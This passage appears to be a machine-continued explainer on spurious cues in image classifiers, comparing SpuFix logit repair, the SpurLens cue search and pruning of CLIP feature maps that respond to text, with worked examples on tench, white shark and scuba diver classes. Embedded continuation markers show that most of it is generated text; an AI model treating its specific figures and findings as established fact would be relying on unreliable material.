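SpuFix transfers as well as it does because ImageNet classifiers learn from the same photographs and pick up many of the same cues. Multimodal language models learn from other collections, and their cues vary more. Boreiko and colleagues found that altering pictures to raise an ImageNet classifier's score for "white shark" added the bars of a diving cage. Using SpurLens, the 2025 automatic search for cues, Hosseini and colleagues found that the strongest cue for white sharks was a boat in Qwen2-VL, the ocean in Qwen3.5 and other fish in three more models.

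A list of cues made for one model may therefore miss cues that another model relies on. For the tench, a repair that addressed only the reliance on people would leave the reliance on other cues, such as nets and fishing rods. SpurLens finds such cues but doesn't remove them.

### Pruning, and the classes that need people

An encoder shared by many classifiers has no "tench" logit to correct. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder, because otherwise every classifier built on it needs its own repair. They tried this on CLIP, which tends to rely on printed text in pictures. From one of its early layers, they removed the feature maps (grids showing where in the picture a pattern occurs) that responded most to text.

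Pruning worked well for trucks. Accuracy on test photographs with an added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs went from 85.0% to 85.2%. The experiment tested pruning only on logos, and the researchers report no such repair for the fish classifier, even though CLIP matched photographs of coho by the angler's face.

Trucks are also an easy case, because a garbage truck is recognisable without its text. A fairer test of the side effects would include ImageNet classes such as "menu" and "street sign", where the text is part of the object. The equivalent classes for testing reliance on people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

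The same neural feature is often spurious for some classes and core for others. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* describes a feature that responds to mountains, which workers judged spurious for the ibex, the marmot and skis but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. A feature that responds to people could easily be spurious for the tench and core for the scuba diver. If its value in a photograph were 1, and its weights were 1 for "tench" and 3 for "scuba diver", removing it would lower the tench score by 1 and the scuba diver score by 3.

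SpuFix changes the logit only of classes for which someone has marked the component as spurious, so it can remove the effect of people on the tench logit without changing the scuba diver logit. Pruning an encoder, by contrast, affects every class at once, including those in classifiers that nobody has built yet. Kauffmann and colleagues themselves note that features for people may be useful in many later tasks.

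Anyone who prunes such features should therefore check accuracy on the three classes of people separately. These classes have only 150 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so even if the network got them all wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points.
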